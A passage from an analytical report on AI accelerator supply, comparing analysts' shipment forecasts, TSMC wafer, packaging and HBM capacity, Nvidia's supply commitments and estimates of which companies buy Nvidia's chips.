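Nomura is therefore probably counting chips as they leave production, before anyone builds them into racks. TrendForce seems to count at a similar point. Its *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) puts Rubin at 22% of Nvidia's high-end GPUs in 2026, or about 1.7 million if the total is 7.7 million. Both numbers are far too high to use as estimates of the supply of working Rubins at the end of 2026.

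### Which chips and servers count

The largest differences between analysts' counts come from which chips they include. The research firm TechInsights counted 3.76 million Nvidia data-centre GPUs in 2023, as Data Center Dynamics reported, while DIGITIMES's figures imply about 1.5 million high-end ones. Nvidia's compute revenue for that year was $38.9 billion, or about $10,000 per GPU in TechInsights' count. An H100 cost more than twice as much, so TechInsights must have included many cheaper GPUs. Dividing the same revenue by 1.5 million gives about $26,000 per GPU, much closer to the price of an H100.

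DIGITIMES's *Strong Momentum expected for Data Center AI Chip Packaging in 2025-2030* (2025) counts 30.5 million "data center AI chips" in 2024, four times DIGITIMES's own high-end total for the year, because it also includes mid-range GPUs, ordinary processors and networking chips. Revenue tallies can differ in the same way. TechInsights' *Data-Center AI Chip Market* (2024) put the whole 2023 market at $17.7 billion, less than half of Nvidia's compute revenue alone.

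Server counts are harder still to compare, as the forecasts for 2027 show:

| Forecaster | What the forecast counts | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | High-end GPU servers, converted to eight GPUs each | 13% to 17% |
| TrendForce | All AI servers | almost 36% |
| Nomura | AI servers | 54% |
| Unnamed analysts | AI servers, counted in trays | 77% |
| DIGITIMES | AI servers | about 85% |

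An NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays (shelves) with four GPUs each. If each tray counts as a server, replacing one eight-GPU server with two trays doubles the number of servers but leaves the number of GPUs unchanged. Bernstein's conversion removes this effect. The firm's forecast also leaves out custom chips, which account for most of the growth DIGITIMES expects.

TrendForce expects growth of 32.2% for all AI servers in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元 AI 伺服器產值年增90%*. DIGITIMES expects 56% for high-end ones, according to 聯合新聞網's *今年全球AI伺服器出貨將破250萬台 GB300、Neo Cloud、OEM為關鍵*. TrendForce's rate is lower partly because it includes cheaper machines. TrendForce expects mid-range and low-end products to make up over 32% of Nvidia's shipments in 2026.

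Which company ranks first can depend on whether servers or chips are counted. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecasts that TPU servers will make up over 40% of the 4.65 million AI servers shipped in 2027, exceeding Nvidia's share. DIGITIMES still expects Nvidia to ship more chips. The DIGITIMES figures imply about four TPUs per server, whereas Nvidia's older designs hold eight GPUs.

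### How earlier forecasts turned out

JP Morgan's forecast for 2025 was too high. The bank expected Nvidia to ship 5.2 million Blackwells that year, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025, 1.8M in 2026*. By Nvidia's own count, it had shipped 3 million packages up to October. Adding two months at that autumn's pace and subtracting the few shipped in late 2024 gives roughly 3.6 million for the calendar year. JP Morgan may have been counting packaged chips that had not yet reached customers, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.6 million.

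For 2026 the bank expected 1.8 million Blackwells and 5.7 million Rubins. The total, 7.5 million, is close to what analysts now estimate, but the bank expected far too many Rubins. Nomura now expects less than a third as many. In April 2026 TrendForce similarly lowered its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end shipments from 29% to 22% and raised Blackwell's from 61% to 71%, but it barely changed its growth forecast for the total, from 26.8% to about 26%. When a new product is late, Nvidia can sell more of the old one, so unit totals stay close to forecast. Their combined computing power still falls short, because each Rubin is faster than the Blackwell that replaces it.

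Analysts were more accurate when they cut their forecasts for GB200 racks in January 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025* reported that they lowered that year's forecast from 50,000 to 80,000 racks down to 25,000 to 35,000, or 1.8 million to 2.5 million GPUs. The old range would have required 3.6 million to 5.8 million GPUs in racks alone, at least as many as all the Blackwells Nvidia probably shipped.

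Even the lower range may have been too high. DIGITIMES later put NVL72 systems at 24% of about 1.5 million high-end servers in 2025. If it counts each tray as a server, that is about 20,000 racks. The same conversion gives 55,000 racks for 2026, in line with most of the bank forecasts, so the assumption about trays seems reasonable.

DIGITIMES first forecast 1.32 million high-end servers for 2025 (Hsiao, *Global AI server market and industry trends, 2025*). By June 2025 it had lowered this to just over a million, but its latest figures imply 1.5 million. Unless the firm changed how it counts in between, the lower forecast was less accurate.

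DIGITIMES's longer-range forecasts became outdated even faster. Its *Tech Forum 2025* (2025) projected that custom chip shipments would grow 21% a year from 2025 to 2029, slightly more than doubling over the four years. A year later, the firm expected them to double in 2027 alone.

DIGITIMES's one-year forecasts for individual custom chips look much steadier. Its *Google TPU stays strong, Inventec confident for 2026 server outlook*, from December 2025, forecast 3.33 million chips for Google in 2026 and 1.47 million for Amazon. Its latest forecast implies 3.42 million and 1.48 million. Designers reserve factory capacity well in advance, so a good forecast one year ahead is plausible. However, this only compares DIGITIMES's forecasts with each other, and neither Google nor Amazon has published a count that would confirm them. Forecasts for smaller programmes are less certain. DIGITIMES forecast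 600,000 chips for Meta in 2026, while TrendForce's *AI ASIC Market Outlook* had forecast a million.

One firm's growth rates don't always fit another's shipment figures. Bernstein expects Google's shipments to rise by more than 90% in 2026. If they reach DIGITIMES's figure of 3.4 million that year, Google shipped at most 1.8 million TPUs in 2025, fewer than the 2.5 million that DIGITIMES gave for 2024. It is more likely that the two firms are counting different things than that TPU shipments fell in 2025.

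### Custom chips and GPUs

DIGITIMES expects custom chips to pass GPUs in 2027, with 15.3 million units against 10.7 million in its original forecast. Google accounts for more than half of the custom total. Forecasts of the timing have changed. TrendForce (2025) suggested that custom chips would pass GPUs in 2026, but three months later estimated that only 27.8% of that year's AI servers would use them, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦估ASIC AI server出貨占比將逼近28% 達近年高峰*. DIGITIMES had expected custom-chip servers to grow faster than GPU servers in 2026, but by October it reported that the GPU share was rising instead, because GB300 racks were shipping smoothly while TPUs were in short supply.

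Custom chips could outnumber GPUs and still supply less computing power. DIGITIMES's figures for 2026 imply 8.5 million GPUs and 7.2 million custom chips. If each GPU is worth 2.5 H100e, like a GB200, the GPUs would supply about 21 million H100e. If every Google chip is a TPUv7, every Amazon chip is twice as fast as a Trainium2, and the rest match Huawei's Ascend 910C, the custom chips would supply about 12 million H100e. On these assumptions, custom chips would make up 46% of the units but about 36% of the computing power.

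In 2027, custom chips would match GPUs in total computing power if the average custom chip were 70% as fast as the average GPU. A TPUv7 is well over 70% as fast as a GB200, but most other custom chips are below 70%. By then Nvidia will be shipping large numbers of Rubins and Google its eighth-generation TPUs, so whether custom chips match GPUs depends on how those two compare.

Market value offers a rough check. Bernstein expects custom chips to make up 20% of the value of all accelerators in 2027. Google pays about a third as much per H100e as Nvidia's customers do. If that ratio holds for custom chips in general, they would provide roughly 40% of the computing power. GPUs would still be ahead, but by less than they are in revenue.

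### Whether growth slows in 2028

Nomura expects AI server shipments to grow by 54% in 2027 but by only about 3% in 2028, mainly because of a shortage of finished data centres. 杨 reports that the bank tracks plans for 79.7 gigawatts of AI data centres, of which only about 37 gigawatts are confirmed or on schedule. A whole site needs 2 kilowatts per accelerator, so 37 gigawatts would support about 18 million accelerators, fewer than DIGITIMES expects companies to ship in 2027 alone. DIGITIMES also warns that North American operators are accumulating a large backlog of unfinished projects because they lack electricity.

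Other analysts expect no such pause. Goldman Sachs expects rack shipments to rise another 55% in 2028, to 163,000, and the big American cloud companies to spend $1.14 trillion that year. Fubon expects 12.4 million Nvidia GPUs and between 12 million and 15 million of Google's ninth-generation TPUs by 2028. If those are annual figures, Nvidia and Google alone would ship about as many accelerators as DIGITIMES expects from the whole industry in 2027. TechSpot treats the TPU number as a rumour, and Fubon doubts that TSMC could make that many without help from Intel. Spending plans are weak evidence of unit shipments when prices are rising. Nomura itself expects AI server revenue to grow by 143% in 2027, much faster than shipments.

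Part of the slowdown may also come from counting units that are getting larger. Bernstein expects high-end GPU servers to grow by less than 10% in 2028, but it attributes this to the design of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra and still expects the whole server market to exceed $1 trillion. Google's ninth-generation TPU will have four compute dies in each package. As packages get larger, a factory can produce much more computing power without making many more packages. Nomura allows for this in its own forecasts, expecting usable packaging output to grow by 29% in the year when server shipments grow by 3%.

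Nomura's case depends on power and construction, which are harder to speed up than chip orders, so it deserves more weight than a projection from spending plans. But the 3% figure could easily change. In July the bank expected TSMC to have packaging capacity for 1.8 million wafers in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *野村：AI半導體景氣周期仍未見頂 上調九家台廠目標價*, and by November it expected 2.6 million. Product delays could also move shipments from one year to another. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Swings In Premarket* says SemiAnalysis reported in July that Nvidia's Kyber rack, designed to hold 144 Rubin Ultra chips, had been delayed from 2027 to 2028. Even if Nomura is right, shipments in 2028 would be slightly above their 2027 level, and a new buyer would be competing for a supply more than 50% larger than in 2026.

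## Evidence from chip factories: wafers, packaging and memory

Every accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and time on a packaging line. The scarcest of these limits how many accelerators the industry can make, however much buyers are willing to spend. Factory capacity is therefore a useful check on unit forecasts. It also helps show whether a large new order would increase production or take accelerators from other customers.

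Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* compares the supply of each component with the amount that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It takes its chip counts mostly from the revenue method, so it can't confirm them independently. It mainly adds an estimate of how much the factories could supply.

### How much the factories can supply

TSMC names its manufacturing processes after lengths in nanometres (nm), although these no longer describe any particular part of the chip. Most leading accelerators in 2025 used its 5 nm family, which includes the "4 nm" process behind Blackwell, or its newer 3 nm family. TSMC reports how much revenue each family earns, but not how many wafers it ships. Epoch AI divides the revenue by an estimated price per wafer, then allows for TSMC having about 90% of the world's capacity. For 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, the calculation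 is:

$8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 = about 400,000 wafers from TSMC

400,000 ÷ 0.9 = about 445,000 wafers worldwide

SemiAnalysis put TSMC's 3 nm shipments that quarter at 385,000 wafers, only 4% below Epoch AI's estimate. Its figures for the other quarters of 2025 were also slightly lower, possibly because Epoch AI assumed the same wafer price all year.

TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity either, so the CoWoS estimates rely on analysts' year-end figures. Epoch AI assumes that capacity grew steadily in between.

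| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| 2026 (projected) | 90,000 to 110,000 |

Epoch AI measures high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in dollars because Micron has published estimates of the whole HBM market, about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the market in a single quarter by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share. Analysts differ on the market shares, so the quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones.

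### How much each chip uses

The next step is to convert the number of chips into components:

logic wafers = packages ÷ (packages' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = packages ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = packages × gigabytes per package × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Yield is the proportion of parts that pass testing. It is typically 50% to 85% for logic dies made with advanced processes, and lower for larger dies. Packaging yields are 95% to 99% for the older version of CoWoS, and somewhat lower for CoWoS-L, the version that Blackwell uses. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package usually wastes the dies and memory inside it.

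Epoch AI also counts chips that factories made but Nvidia couldn't sell. In April 2025, the United States restricted exports of the H20, a Hopper chip designed for China, which left Nvidia with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 of them. These chips had used wafers, memory and packaging capacity without producing any revenue. Chips still in stock or in production need a similar adjustment. The components of an H200 cost only about $3,480, so a few billion dollars of inventory at cost can represent a very large number of chips.

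### Packaging ran short first, then memory

| Component | Four designers, 2024 | Four designers, 2025 | Nvidia alone, 2024 | Nvidia alone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 nm and 5 nm | about 7% | about 10% | 5% | 7% |
| CoWoS packaging | over 80% | about 87% | 53% | 59% |
| HBM, by value | about 66% | about 90% | 46% | 69% |

Epoch AI doesn't give a combined packaging share for 2024, but it can be estimated from the other figures. Nvidia used about 187,000 CoWoS wafers that year, or 53% of a total of about 350,000. AMD used another 49,000 and Google 51,000, which brings the three companies' combined share to 82% before adding Amazon. Epoch AI has also published slightly different estimates for 2025, of over 90% for both packaging and memory and about 12% for logic.

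Packaging was the tightest component in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used 98% to 99% of the supply. Their share then fell to around 85% as TSMC added capacity. Memory became tighter over the same period, as their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

Logic was less of a problem because phones, PCs and many other products use the same processes. Apple alone probably bought more 3 nm wafers than all four accelerator designers combined. That capacity was also heavily used, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) argues that accelerator designers could get more of it by outbidding other customers. CoWoS and HBM had few other customers to outbid.

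One company can also take a large share of a growing HBM supply. Nvidia's HBM purchases rose from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the whole market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion. Nvidia accounted for about $16 billion of the $17 billion increase, and all other buyers' purchases grew from roughly $10 billion to $11 billion.

There were two main reasons. Nvidia needed much more memory for each chip, since a B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and an H100 has 80. US export controls also cut off most Chinese buyers at the end of 2024, which left more memory for Nvidia and the other American designers. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China that December, as Chinese companies stockpiled them before the rules took effect. Buyers other than the four designers accounted for about 36% of the HBM market in that quarter and 15% in the next.

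Outside estimates broadly support these shares. JP Morgan put Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, close to Epoch AI's 187,000. TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM spending in 2025 at 68%, against Epoch AI's 69%. The estimates for Google differ more. JP Morgan assigned 96,000 CoWoS wafers to Broadcom in 2025, while Epoch AI assigned 81,000 to Google's TPUs. However, the bank's figure may include chips that Broadcom helps to design for other companies.

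### How many accelerators TSMC could package in 2026

Packaging capacity gives a rough estimate of accelerator output that doesn't depend on revenue. The main unknown is how many packages fit on a wafer. A Blackwell package holds two logic dies of roughly 800 square millimetres each and eight stacks of memory. Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 millimetres for each stack, so the dies and memory together cover about 2,570 square millimetres. With small gaps between the parts, the base might measure 50 by 55 millimetres. About 16 bases that size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer.

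If TSMC's monthly packaging capacity grew steadily from 70,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2026, it would average 85,000 over the year. However, accelerators sold in 2026 entered packaging about eight weeks before sale, when capacity was lower, so the average for those accelerators is about 80,000.

| Accelerators sold in 2026 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers per month | 74,000 | 80,000 | 87,000 |
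| CoWoS wafers over the year | 880,000 | 970,000 | 1.05 million |
| Packages per wafer | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Packaging yield | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Accelerators | 11 million | 15 million | 20 million |

The first two rows use the low, middle and high values from the capacity estimates. The packages per wafer and the yields are assumptions. The high case allows for the many custom chips that are smaller than a Blackwell.

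DIGITIMES' figures imply 15.8 million high-end accelerators in 2026. Excluding about 1.2 million from Huawei, which doesn't use TSMC's packaging, leaves 14.6 million, almost exactly the central estimate. But the calculation assumes that every CoWoS wafer goes into an accelerator. If the four largest designers again take 87% of the capacity, they would get just under 13 million accelerators. DIGITIMES' figure for Nvidia, Google and Amazon is 12.6 million, before adding AMD. The two methods agree well, although a different assumption about package size could easily change the result by several million.

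The same method works reasonably well for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers were available for chips sold that year. At 16 packages per wafer and a 95% yield, they would make 8.8 million to 9.5 million accelerators. DIGITIMES had forecast over 10 million. The wafer-based estimate should be slightly lower than the forecast, because DIGITIMES includes Chinese chips and because Hoppers and many TPUs are smaller than Blackwells.

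Packaging capacity can also be used to test forecasts for 2027. DIGITIMES' original forecast was 25.95 million accelerators, of which Chinese factories would make about 14%, according to 聯合新聞網. That leaves 22.3 million for TSMC and its partners. At about 15 good packages per wafer, they would need almost 1.5 million CoWoS wafers, or an average of 122,000 a month. Capacity would have to grow from 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to about 145,000 a year later. That 45% increase is similar to the one projected for 2026, so the forecast is achievable in terms of packaging, but it would also require enough memory and substrates.

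### Months to make a chip, years to build a factory

An accelerator takes about half a year to make. Advanced wafers commonly spend three to four months in the factory. Getting from finished wafer to sale then takes about ten weeks, including about eight from the start of packaging. Epoch AI gives a range of 8 to 14 weeks from finished wafer to sale, and 6 to 10 weeks from the start of packaging to sale. These are typical times for a line that already has materials and a free slot. They don't include the wait before production starts or the time needed to install the finished chips.

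A customer can receive chips sooner if the designer gives it chips already in production. In January 2026 Nvidia had $8.8 billion of unfinished products in inventory, and Epoch AI assumes about 70% of them had reached the packaging stage. Nvidia could send chips at that stage to a new customer within weeks, but only if the customers expecting them agreed to wait or had lower priority.

The time needed to add capacity depends on the component. Packaging has expanded quickly. At the midpoints of analysts' estimates, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. Packaging equipment works with much coarser features than logic-die equipment, and companies can often install it in existing buildings. A packaging shortage can therefore ease within about a year, as it did in 2025.

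New logic and memory factories take several years to reach volume production. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Expanding an established site may be faster, but the company still has to construct the building, install hundreds of machines and raise yields. Moomoo's summary of Micron's June 2026 earnings call lists the complexity of building new factories among the reasons memory supply is constrained. Micron has also signed a multi-year contract for lithography machines with the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced kind.

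A faster option for memory makers is to switch existing production lines from ordinary memory to HBM. This leaves less memory for phones and PCs, so people who buy ordinary computers bear some of the cost of the AI build-out. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports that high memory and system prices were already holding back sales of consumer PCs in mid-2026.

### The shortages of late 2026

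HBM is still scarce. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that all three major suppliers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. In September, Micron's chief executive said that customers had contracted for more than 75% of the next year's output, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026). A new customer would have to compete for the rest at much higher prices.

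Memory is also the most expensive part of the package. Epoch AI estimates that its share of accelerator component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Designers can respond to the shortage by using less memory in each accelerator. 聯合新聞網 reports industry rumours that Nvidia may offer versions of its Rubin Ultra accelerator with different amounts of HBM. Versions with less HBM would let Nvidia ship more accelerators from the same memory supply, but they would be worse at running large models.

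Advanced logic is becoming scarcer as accelerators move to the 3 nm process. DIGITIMES expects 75% of high-end accelerators to use it in 2027, or about 19.6 million chips. Suppose that each needs two dies as large as Blackwell's. About 60 such dies fit on a wafer, and at a yield of two thirds, 40 of them would work. The industry would then need:

19.6 million × 2 ÷ 40 = 980,000 wafers

That is 55% of a year's worldwide 3 nm supply at the late-2025 rate. The true share will probably be lower, because many custom chips use less silicon and TSMC will have added capacity by then. Even so, accelerator designers would be competing for wafers mainly with each other. They would be too large to get more by slightly outbidding phone makers, as small customers could.

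Some of the newest shortages involve the substrate, a small, dense circuit board beneath each finished package that connects it to the rest of the server. The substrate contains layers of an insulating film called ABF and a core reinforced with woven glass. Ordinary glass cloth expands too much when the chip heats up, which can bend the substrate and break its connections, so manufacturers need low-expansion cloth such as T-glass. Larger accelerators need larger substrates with more layers, so demand for these materials rises faster than the number of chips.

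DIGITIMES expects the main bottlenecks in 2027 to include HBM, T-glass and other low-expansion glass cloth, advanced ABF substrates, and complex circuit boards. Of these, Epoch AI estimates the supply of only HBM. It groups substrates with other auxiliary components, which together made up only about 10% of component costs in late 2025. A shortage of a cheap part can still delay accelerator production, and a model that tracks only logic, packaging and memory wouldn't capture such a shortage.

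In November 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to add substrate capacity at existing factories. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026), Kinsus will expand the ABF substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its previous level. If glass cloth remains scarce, however, the extra substrate lines may not raise output much. Nvidia also has an agreement worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and is supporting an expansion at SPIL, another packaging company, so TSMC's own capacity will become a less complete measure of how many accelerators the industry can package.

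### How Nvidia reserves supply years ahead

Nvidia secures components by promising to buy them, or to pay for factory capacity, long before it needs them. These supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026), the commitments have typically covered TSMC's wafers and packaging as well as HBM. Nvidia attributed both increases mainly to memory.

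The two most recent totals can be compared by the financial year in which the payments are due. Nvidia's financial year 2028 covers most of calendar 2027.

| Payments due in | As of July 2026 | As of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of financial 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| Financial 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| Financial 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| Financial 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
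| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

Nvidia described the new memory agreements as multiyear, but most of the increase was for fiscal 2028. Its commitments for that year rose by $116 billion in a single quarter. Nvidia forecasts that its revenue will grow by about 75% that year, which would bring it to roughly $740 billion. At the company's expected gross margin of 72% to 73%, its products would cost about $204 billion to make, almost the same as the $203 billion it has committed.

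The match is partly a coincidence, because some of the components will go into products that Nvidia sells a year later, and some of its costs don't involve long-term commitments. But the comparison suggests that by October Nvidia had reserved most of what it expected to need for the following year, up from less than half in July.

The dollar figures exaggerate the growth in physical supply. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. A commitment can also reserve existing capacity, which changes who gets the components but not the total supply.

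Other companies sign similar contracts. Micron's long-term agreements guarantee it at least $100 billion of revenue (S&P Global, 2026), and customers have backed them with about $18 billion in cash deposits. Under the "take-or-pay" terms tied to those deposits, customers must pay even if they no longer want the memory. Such reservations leave less capacity for later buyers.

### Whether a large new order adds supply

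A million Blackwells would need about 66,000 CoWoS wafers, at 16 packages per wafer and a 95% yield. That is less than a month of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025, or around 7% of the capacity available for chips sold in 2026. A million B300s would also need 288 million gigabytes of HBM. The industry could fill an order of this size, but the order is far too large to fill from spare capacity while memory is sold out.

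Within about a year, most of the accelerators would therefore have to come from other customers. Nvidia can already sell more than it can make. In August 2026, its customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double in the next financial year, but the company expected enough supply for growth of only about 70%. Fortune (2026) quotes Jensen Huang as saying of the supply chain, "Everybody is really running flat out." Under those conditions, another order lengthens the queue but does little to speed up production.

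Supply isn't completely fixed, though. Suppliers can improve yields, add packaging lines or switch memory production to HBM, and designers can sell older chips from stock. By November, Nvidia had raised its growth forecast from 70% to 75%, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. The increase is worth about $21 billion, only roughly 3% of the revenue it expects that year, even though Nvidia is the industry's largest customer and had committed another $111 billion in a quarter. Stronger demand and higher prices may explain some of the increase.

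Over several years, a large order can lead to more production. Memory makers have lost money in the past when they built too much capacity and prices fell, so they have reason to be cautious about new factories. A customer that guarantees to buy the output takes on part of that risk. Epoch AI notes that some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, so much of the capacity companies are paying for now will probably arrive too late to end the shortage before then.

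It is hard to tell how much capacity any one order adds, because suppliers are already expanding for existing customers. If construction crews and lithography machines are the main constraint, more money will mostly raise prices. If suppliers are holding back because they fear a glut, a long guaranteed contract could persuade them to build more. A newcomer that wants accelerators for only a year or two can't offer such a contract. It would have to rely on a designer such as Nvidia for part of the supply that the designer has already reserved.

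## Evidence on who receives the chips

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales to individual companies. Its regulatory filings give the revenue shares of its largest direct customers without naming them, and many of these customers are server makers. Analysts estimate what one company buys by combining Nvidia's group figures with their own purchase counts and the buyers' capital spending.

### Nvidia's customer groups

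Until early 2026, Nvidia's executives usually gave a rough percentage of revenue that came from "large cloud service providers" or "hyperscalers" when they presented quarterly results, and the term varied by quarter. Epoch AI takes the first term to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and the second to mean those four plus Meta, which doesn't sell cloud services. It assumes that the percentages include hardware bought through server makers, because direct sales to so few companies could hardly reach half of Nvidia's revenue.

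In May 2026 Nvidia began publishing dollar figures for two customer groups instead. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, and "AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise" (ACIE) covers everyone else, including neoclouds (Nvidia, 2026). Gizmodo interpreted the change as an attempt to convince investors that Nvidia's customers were becoming more diverse.

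Three months later Nvidia moved one company from ACIE to Hyperscale, citing a change in that company's business model, and recalculated the earlier quarters. The table compares the executives' original statements with the shares implied by Nvidia's May and August figures. The last row uses the October results.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's statement at the time | Hyperscale share, May definition | Hyperscale share, August definition |
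|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud providers, roughly 45% | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud providers, just under 50% | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 58% | 59% |
| October 2025 | None | 59% | 69% |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers, slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% |
| April 2026 | None | 50% | 57% |
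| July 2026 | None | not published | 55% |
| October 2026 | None | not published | 56% |

Hyperscalers took either slightly over half or more than two thirds of Nvidia's sales in the quarter ending January 2026, depending on the definition. The choice of definition can also reverse the trend. Under the August definition, their share fell by 13 percentage points in a year, but it appears to have risen if the "about 50%" of 2025 is compared with the 56% of October 2026.

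Tom's Hardware reports growth of 71% for Hyperscale and 195% for ACIE in the October quarter, which matches the August definition. Over the year to that quarter, hyperscalers' purchases rose from $35.1 billion to $60.1 billion, while everyone else's rose from $16.1 billion to $47.5 billion.

The older statements also fit poorly with Epoch AI's reading of them. According to those statements, large cloud providers accounted for just under 50% of data-centre revenue in the quarter ending April 2025. Adding Meta should raise that figure, but the May definition, which includes Meta, gives 45%. Either Nvidia's groups differed slightly from the ones Epoch AI assumed, or Nvidia later changed its estimates of where the server makers' machines had gone.

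### Dividing the total among the hyperscalers

Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google's parent company for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought more than twice as many Hopper GPUs in 2024 as any other company.

Omdia's counts are more useful for comparing companies than for absolute numbers. Its figure for Meta is 224,000, but Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 that year. Epoch AI suspects that Omdia may have counted only part of the year. Epoch AI therefore scales Omdia's figures to fit Nvidia's revenue, averages them with Bloomberg's, and divides by 88% to convert shares of Nvidia's total revenue into shares of its data-centre revenue.

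For 2025 there were no comparable analyst figures, so Epoch AI adjusted the older shares to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending.

| Company | Hoppers bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 21% | 21% | $110 billion |
| Meta | 224,000 | 11% | 13% | $72 billion |
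| Amazon | 196,000 | 8% | 9% | highest of the five |
| Google | 169,000 | 8% | 9% | $90 billion |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 5% | 7% to 8% | $35 billion |

Capital spending is most informative for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia hardware would have been a smaller part of its capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That seems unlikely for a company building out AI, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of the share to 13%. This implies that Meta spent about $25 billion on Nvidia hardware, or 35% of its capital spending. The same calculation gives 37% for Microsoft.

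Oracle's 7% to 8% share works out at around 40% of its capital spending. The higher proportion is plausible because Oracle leases its data centres and says the vast majority of its capital spending goes on equipment. At that share, Oracle would have bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI compared the estimate with Oracle's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, where about 250,000 H100e were installed by September.

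Capital spending is much weaker evidence for Google and Amazon, because it also covers their own chips and, for Amazon, warehouses. Their 9% shares rest mostly on the analysts' older estimates and on press reports that each had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. That amount would be about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025, so a much smaller share is unlikely, but the reports don't show whether the true figure is 7% or 11%.

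Nvidia's new figures provide a useful check on the combined total because Epoch AI wrote its method in April 2026, a month before they were published. Epoch AI's shares for the five companies add up to almost 60% for most of 2025, and it lowered them to 53% for the final quarter, when Nvidia said that other customers were growing faster. The total for the whole financial year is about 57%, compared with 55% under Nvidia's May definition. The split between the five companies is less certain. Epoch AI's separate calculation from capital spending gives Microsoft 18% and Meta 11%, two or three points below the shares it adopted.

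Revenue shares also slightly understate how many chips the hyperscalers receive, because they pay 5% to 10% less than neoclouds for similar servers. Epoch AI corrects for this with a formula:

chips per dollar, relative to the average = (1 − hyperscalers' market share × discount) ÷ (1 − discount)

If buyers making up half the market get a 10% discount, their share of the chips would be about 1.06 times their share of revenue (0.95 ÷ 0.90). Microsoft, with 21% of revenue, would then receive about 22% of the chips.

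### The company that Nvidia reclassified

Nvidia's two sets of figures accidentally give away what one customer bought. Subtracting the May figures for Hyperscale from the August ones leaves the purchases of the company that moved:

| Financial year or quarter | Purchases | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $6.1 billion | 5% |
| Year to January 2026 | $18.1 billion | 9% |
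| Quarter to January 2026 | $8.4 billion | 13% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $5.2 billion | 7% |

Nvidia hasn't named the company. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SPCX Now Accounts for 5% of Nvidia Revenue* (2026) reports that the investor Gene Munster believes it is SpaceX, which merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models. This is consistent with SpaceX's change of business model, since it built its Colossus data centre for Grok and then turned it into a rental business (The Next Web, 2026).

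The amounts also match reasonably well. At $26,000 per Hopper and $40,000 per Blackwell, and after the usual deductions for networking and software, the company's purchases up to October 2025 come to almost 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had about 550,000 H100e running at the end of that year, and some of the chips bought in the autumn were probably not yet installed.

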